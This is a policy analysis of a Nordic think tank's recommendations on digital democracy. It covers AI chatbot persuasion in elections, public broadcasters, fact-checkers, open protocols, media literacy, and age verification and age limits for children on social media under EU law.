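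The effects of AI persuasion can be large enough to matter in an election. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for real candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans in 2024, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points. However, these people had agreed to take part in a study, and voters at home can close the chat.

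The evidence gives a Nordic task force a reason to look closely at chatbots, which the members discussed mainly as tools for writing text. Under Article 50, a voter must be told that she is talking to a machine, but she still cannot tell from this which of its arguments are false.

### Public service media and fact-checkers

In recommendation 4A, the members asked for public service media to have a strong mandate to publish online, in any format, and to use algorithms openly. They also wanted broadcasters to work with partners to develop public alternatives to commercial platforms, within EU state aid rules, which limit how far governments can subsidise an organisation that competes with private companies.

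The rules have already caused trouble in Finland. In 2017 Finnmedia, an association of commercial media, complained to the European Commission that the public broadcaster, Yle, was breaking state aid rules by publishing written articles on its website, because its legal remit did not mention text. Parliament amended the law in March 2022, and Yle now has to connect most of its written journalism to audio or video. A year later the think tank asked for nearly the opposite without mentioning the case. A broadcaster under such limits would struggle to get permission to run a social network.

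The members had stronger evidence for supporting public broadcasters. In interviews that Horowitz and Tveen summarise, experts agreed that these broadcasters play a significant role, perhaps the most important one, in countering false information. They valued the broadcasters' ability to reach groups at the margins of public debate, such as young people and linguistic minorities. Since August 2025 the European Media Freedom Act has required EU countries to give public service media adequate and predictable funding. It lets each country define its broadcasters' mandate.

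Recommendation 4B asked for more support for independent fact-checkers, who in return should work "at a pace that matches the spread" of false information. Much of what is known about their situation comes from NORDIS, Bechmann and Horowitz's network, which has an interest in better funding. Its findings are specific enough to be useful anyway:

- **Size:** Norway and Denmark have fact-checkers with large newsrooms and established routines, while those in Sweden and Finland are small.
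- **Cooperation:** News media in Denmark, Sweden and Finland mostly check facts themselves. In Norway, media owners work with the fact-checking organisation Faktisk, and so does the public broadcaster NRK.
- **Technology:** Software can help find suspicious claims, but it cannot replace the whole process. There are too few fact-checks to train it on, particularly in small languages.

The last finding makes the demand for speed unrealistic. Fact-checkers often have to call a ministry or find an expert to check a claim, while someone can write a false post without doing either. They would do better to focus on the claims that matter most.

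Fact-checkers need independence because they choose which claims to check. NORDIS researchers compared two large databases of fact-checks on COVID-19, one from the journalism institute Poynter and one from Google, and found that they contained very different stories. A fact-checker can therefore mislead by what it leaves out, even if every verdict is correct. Governments that pay fact-checkers might influence what they check, and so might platforms. NORDIS itself had early support from Facebook.

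Platform money is also unreliable. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Horowitz and Tveen report that fact-checkers need a national policy that secures their funding and independence. A multi-year grant from a body outside the ministry would probably do this better than the yearly budget.

### Volunteers, open protocols and digital literacy

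Much public debate takes place in volunteer-run groups on subjects from parenthood to the local town. In recommendation 3A, the members suggested small grants for the administrators of large public groups, free training, and projects to improve debate. Their only source on these groups was a 2022 report by Analyse & Tal, Bornakke's firm.

The think tank wanted Big Tech to fund the grants for moderators but did not say whether the companies would pay voluntarily or through a tax. Voluntary funding would make moderators dependent on the companies whose platforms they use. If a ministry distributed the money, it would have to decide which groups deserve it, and a group that criticises the government might reasonably refuse. Training avoids most of these problems because anyone can take a free course without the state approving of their group.

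In Recommendation 3B, the members addressed the dependence on large platforms by asking governments to fund public and civic alternatives, again within state aid rules, and to support open protocols such as ActivityPub, a common technical standard that lets separate social networks exchange posts. When a user publishes something, her server sends it to her followers' servers, much as email works between providers. She can therefore change provider without losing contact with people who stay behind.

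It is hard to get people to switch networks. Someone whose local sports club organises everything on Facebook gains little from joining a better network alone. ActivityPub would let people communicate across the two networks only if the large platform used it too, and EU law does not require this. The Digital Markets Act obliges the biggest messaging services to connect with smaller rivals on request, but has no such rule for social networks. Public institutions could start by posting on open networks as well as on Facebook, which would cost little and would not require anyone to leave.

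The think tank expected more diverse platforms to strengthen social trust. However, *What do we know about digital public debate* (Gulbrandsen and Just, 2025), a review of Nordic studies, concludes that growing digital participation goes together with falling trust in institutions. This correlation does not prove causation, but it suggests that new forums will not automatically restore trust.

Under recommendation 2B, the governments would run an open online hub with teaching materials, curricula and support for teachers, librarians and journalists. Some of the content already existed. The Finnish fact-checker Faktabaari had produced a free guide to digital information literacy with the innovation fund Sitra, and the University of Helsinki piloted a bachelor's course in spring 2023. The hub would have to translate such material and keep it up to date. Faktabaari, for example, was already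 writing a chapter on ChatGPT that autumn.

Media authorities in Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden have since developed a pilot index of media literacy, and the first results were due at a conference in September 2025, according to the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Svar på rekommendation 3/2025* (2025). The authorities intend to repeat the measurements regularly. The index could show which groups need help and whether their skills improve over time, but it does not teach those skills or serve as a hub. To show whether a particular course works, the authorities would also need to compare people who took it with similar people who did not.

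## Protecting children online

Digital literacy teaching helps people cope with existing platforms. To protect children, the think tank also wanted to change the platforms, and it explained how in recommendation 2A. Governments have since gone further than the think tank proposed, particularly with age limits for social media.

### The four requests in recommendation 2A

The Nordic Think Tank for Tech and Democracy asked the Nordic countries to do four things:

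1. Push for an EU law that obliges platforms to offer settings with which citizens, and children in particular, can control their own use.
2. Set up a task force to commission a meta-analysis of possible harm to wellbeing and "the democratic space", and then to propose Nordic policies based on it.
3. Apply a precautionary principle to new functions, so that platforms have to assess, document and counter possible harm.
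4. Work for a legal requirement that social media platforms verify users' ages effectively and have parental controls on by default.

The members described social media and screen time as "associated with" loneliness, lack of sleep and unhealthy comparison with others, which leaves open whether the platforms cause these problems. A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, would show more precisely how strong the association is. It would not show whether social media causes the problems if most of the studies only measured how much teenagers used it and how they felt.

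The members wanted age checks without waiting for that analysis. The precautionary principle supports this, since it allows governments to act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. But age checks can also do harm, and the members did not ask for a similar analysis of them. They asked only that the policy respect minors' privacy and freedom of expression and draw on experience in France, Germany and an EU age-check project.

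The think tank did not propose a minimum age. Most large platforms already set a minimum of 13 in their terms, so a law requiring them to check users' ages properly would have met the think tank's request.

The members also suggested, without explaining why, that verification might "eventually" extend from age to identity. Privacy campaigners often warn that age checks will lead to identity checks. Identity checks would make it easier to trace people who post threats, but would also expose a teenager who asks strangers for advice about violence at home.

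### What the DSA already requires for minors

Under Article 28 of the DSA, platforms that minors can use must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. Only the smallest companies are exempt. Platforms may not show advertising based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. But the article does not require them to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor, so in 2023 many still relied on the birth date a child typed in.

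The European Commission published guidelines on protecting children online in July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with Article 28 of the Digital Services Act. It no longer accepts a typed-in birth date as a reliable age check. Under the guidelines, platforms should verify users' ages for pornography and gambling, but can estimate them where the risk is lower. They should also make minors' accounts private by default and switch off autoplay, push notifications and "streaks", which reward children for using an app every day.

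The guidelines cover many of the user controls the think tank wanted, but only for minors. Adults have fewer rights. For example, very large platforms must offer them a feed that does not rely on profiling, but do not have to switch off autoplay.

The precautionary principle is also partly law. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks before they launch a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In spring 2024, TikTok launched the app TikTok Lite in France and Spain. It gave users points for watching videos, which they could exchange for rewards. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days and in August made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU.

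The Commission acted quickly in that case, but only after the launch. Companies decide for themselves whether a new function is important enough to need an assessment. The think tank's version would have covered all new functions, including those on smaller platforms.

### How a platform can check someone's age

Platforms have three main ways to check age, and each has different weaknesses:

| Method | Privacy | Accuracy | How a child might get round it |
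|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of an identity document, often with a selfie | Poor: a company handles the user's name, birth date and picture | High | Borrow an older person's document |
| Facial age estimation from a selfie | Better: no name, but a company still processes the face | Low for users close to the age limit | Ask an older friend to pose |
| Digital wallet that proves only that the user is old enough | Good, if well designed | High | Borrow an unlocked phone |

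The main danger with identity documents is theft. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had breached a contractor and might have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users. Many had sent the photos to dispute a decision about their age.

Facial age estimation avoids storing documents, but it is too imprecise to tell a 14-year-old from a 15-year-old. The US standards institute NIST tested six algorithms in 2024, and the best was wrong by about three years on average. To allow for this, a platform can let in only those who look at least 18 and ask everyone else for other proof of age. Most 15- to 17-year-olds would then need a document or a digital wallet anyway.

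With a wallet, the state does the checking. Suppose that a 15-year-old in Aarhus wants a TikTok account in a country with a limit of 15:

1. She logs in with her electronic ID, and a public authority looks up her birth date in the population register.
2. The authority places a signed proof on her phone that she is 15 or over.
3. TikTok asks for the proof, and her phone sends it.

TikTok does not learn her name or birth date, and the authority does not learn that she joined TikTok. The Commission's design uses each proof only once, because platforms that received identical proofs from her phone could compare records and recognise her.

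The Nordic countries are well placed to use digital identity wallets. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Declaration from the Nordic and Baltic Ministers of Digitalisation* (2025), which promotes the European digital identity wallet, cites the Nordic-Baltic region's reliance on electronic identification and its high-quality population registers. But some people lack an electronic ID, including some recent immigrants and elderly people. A platform cannot tell who is a child without checking adults too, so these people would need another way to prove their age or would lose access.

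No age-check method stops a child from using a VPN, which makes a phone appear to be in another country. VPN apps rose to the top of the British download charts when the UK introduced age checks in July 2025. An EU-wide rule would reduce this problem, since a child in Malmö would gain nothing by appearing to be in Germany.

### The dispute over age limits

A parent who keeps a 12-year-old off Snapchat when the rest of the class uses it may leave the child out of conversations and parties. Many parents therefore give in, even if most of them would rather wait. Unlike parental controls, which each family sets for itself, an age limit can solve this problem because it applies to the whole class at once.

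Supporters also cite evidence on health. The Danish EU Presidency's *A pressing need to protect minors in the digital environment* (2025) includes World Health Organization figures showing that the share of adolescents with problematic social media use rose from 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2022. "Problematic" means showing signs of addiction, such as failing to cut down. The increase is worrying, but the pandemic may have contributed to it, and unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more. An age limit would also restrict the roughly nine in ten adolescents who did not have this problem.

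Some children's organisations want stricter age checks. Johanne Schmidt-Nielsen, who leads Save the Children in Denmark, told Euronews (2024) that "actual age verification" and rules on age-appropriate content were needed. Rules on content would also protect 15- and 16-year-olds, whom an age limit of 15 would not cover.

UNICEF believes the present situation is failing children and overwhelming families, according to *Nordic organizations collaborate for children in digital environment*, published by the UN's regional information centre. But it has also warned that bans may backfire if children move to less regulated services or hide what they do online. A 13-year-old who joins a platform using a false age may see an adult's feed and be afraid to tell a parent when something goes wrong. Governments can reduce this risk by keeping design rules for minors alongside an age limit, and by penalising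 platforms rather than children.

Children also have rights to information and expression. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child stressed that these rights apply online, although it supported robust age checks for products that are illegal for children. This objection is awkward for the think tank, because it complained that few young people take part in public debate online, and a limit of 15 or 16 would exclude many of them by law. Supporters of a limit can reply that young people blame the harsh tone of debate for this, and that a 14-year-old can still write to a newspaper or join a youth council, but those audiences are much smaller.

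Privacy authorities object mainly to the methods. In 2022 the French data protection authority, CNIL, assessed existing age checks for reliability, coverage of the whole population and respect for privacy, and found none that met all three requirements. The French experience, which the think tank recommended learning from, therefore partly shows the limits of age checks. The EU's data protection authorities were more favourable in a joint statement in February 2025, accepting that age checks can protect children, provided that companies cannot use them to identify, locate or track people.

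A good wallet could meet that condition, but uploading passports to each platform probably could not. The privacy objection is therefore a strong argument about which method to require, but a weaker one against any age limit. The objection would become much stronger if governments also checked identity, as the think tank suggests.

### What the Nordic ministers did with recommendation 2A

The culture ministers discussed the think tank's advice in Oslo in autumn 2023 and decided to focus on a few issues. Besides co-financing the working group on children, they agreed to arrange a roundtable between Nordic ministers and the tech giants, according to the Nordic Council of Ministers.

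It is unclear whether the roundtable took place. Nordic justice ministers met Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok in December 2024, but they discussed organised crime, including criminals who recruit children online. Their statement, *Fælles erklæring fra nordiske justitsministre* (2024), published by Greenland's government, Naalakkersuisut, lists no minister from Finland or Iceland.

The working group became part of a project that runs from 2024 to 2026 under the Nordic Welfare Centre, an institution of the Nordic Council of Ministers. Nordic Welfare Centre's *Safer Digital Democracy* states that the project follows up the think tank's recommendation 2A. The Nordic ministers for culture, for social affairs and health, and for Nordic co-operation started the project together. The steering group includes media, public health and education authorities as well as youth experts, and a separate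 group of researchers and national specialists does the expert work.

The Centre planned an analysis of existing research, recommendations for joint Nordic action, and a report in which children and young people give their own views. The analysis was to cover the main benefits of digital media as well as the harms. This improves on the think tank's request, which mentioned only harms, because a government cannot judge an age limit without knowing what children would lose. But the Centre planned to study children's wellbeing, while the think tank had also wanted evidence on adults and on democratic debate.

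In April 2025 the Nordic Council's parliamentarians asked the ministers, in recommendation 3/2025, for another working group to examine how common Nordic regulation and national measures could strengthen digital consumer protection. The culture ministers replied on 23 June that the existing project had the skills and mandate to deal with these questions. They passed the parliamentarians' concerns to the project leader, declined to set up a new group and declared the recommendation fulfilled, according to the Nordic Council of Ministers.

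A second group would probably have duplicated much of the work, but the ministers called the request fulfilled before the project had delivered its results. They said they did not want to prejudge its conclusions. They expected its recommendations by autumn 2026 at the latest and said these could form the basis for joint regulation.

In early December 2026, the Nordic Welfare Centre's project page, *Nordic co-operation on a safer digital democracy for children and youth*, had recordings of three seminars, the latest from 11 August, but no analysis or recommendations. It is unclear whether the Centre has published them elsewhere. By December, the Nordic prime ministers had already called for age limits.

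### Age limits and the Marienborg Manifesto

Several later decisions resemble recommendation 2A but have no documented connection to it. In October 2025, ministers from 27 European countries signed the Jutland Declaration, which Denmark drafted during its EU presidency. They called for an EU legal requirement that social media verify users' ages effectively and protect their privacy, according to MLex's *25 EU countries back Danish statement on stronger protection for children online* (2025). Estonia and Belgium were the only EU members that did not sign.

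This is almost exactly what the think tank had asked the Nordic countries to work for. But the Danish government's own expert group on the tech giants had also recommended privacy-safe age verification and raising the age of consent for data processing from 13 to 16. The Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *En tryg barndom i en digital virkelighed* lists both proposals. Denmark might well have taken the same position without the Nordic group.

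The Nordic prime ministers took up the subject at their summer meeting in Denmark in August 2026, discussing falling school results and poor mental health among the young. Digi.no's *Støre slår alarm om barn og sosiale medier* (2026) reports that Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre called it a shared responsibility of all the Nordic governments.

On 27 October the leaders of all eight countries and territories issued the Marienborg Manifesto in Helsinki. The Swedish government classes it as a declaration of intent (Regeringskansliet, *Nordisk statsministerdeklaration om ungdomar och sociala medier*, 2026). The three main points the leaders agreed on were tougher regulation of the tech giants, age limits for social media, and the removal of private smart devices from schools, according to a press release from the Danish Prime Minister's Office (summarised in Frølich, *Danmark forpligter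 sig i nyt manifest*, 2026). Frølich's summary of the press release does not mention the think tank.

The leaders also promised to coordinate bills and exchange ideas, according to B.T.'s *Nordiske ledere vil med erklæring beskytte børn mod tech-giganter* (2026). They named artificial intelligence as a risk to children alongside smartphones and social media, as Xinhua's *Nordic leaders call for overhaul of digital platforms to protect children* (2026) reports. Recommendation 2A covers neither AI nor phones in schools. The manifesto creates no enforceable rules, as Lahti (2026) notes in *Nordic countries unite to protect children from tech giants*, and the published summaries give no common age limit. Denmark and Norway have chosen different ones, and the Commission has proposed a third set of rules:

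| | Age limit | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | A parliamentary majority has decided to introduce it, and it should take effect on 1 July 2027 |
| Norway | The calendar year in which a child turns 16 | Government proposal |
| EU KIDS Act | 15 for an independent account, with restricted accounts from 13 | Commission proposal of September 2026 |

Norway would tie its age limit to the calendar year, treating everyone born in the same year alike. This suits the argument about school classes better than a limit based on birthdays, because classmates could join together.

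National age limits are difficult to enforce under EU law. The DSA harmonises the duties of platforms, so a member state cannot simply add its own. In 2023, after Google, Meta and TikTok challenged Austria's rules, the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a member state cannot impose general obligations on platforms based in another. France adopted an age limit of 15 the same year but never brought it into force, after the Commission objected that it conflicted with EU law.

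In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission gives governments more freedom by accepting that national law may set a minimum age for certain social media, as long as that law respects EU law. The Commission then expects platforms to verify that age under Article 28. Denmark could therefore choose the age, but it would depend largely on the Commission to act against a very large platform that ignored the limit.

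The EU KIDS Act would set a common rule that children under 13 could not have accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could use "mini accounts" set up by their parents, with limited contacts and at most an hour of use a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Platforms would have to switch off AI chatbots for minors and could face fines of up to 6% (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*). The proposal also covers the design of services, which LaCasse describes as "safety-by-design" in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. The European Parliament and the member states must still approve it.

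Norway would have to enforce its limit without the Commission's help, because the DSA is not yet part of the EEA Agreement. If the KIDS Act later became part of that agreement, Norway might have to lower its limit to 15, unless the final law lets countries set a higher one.
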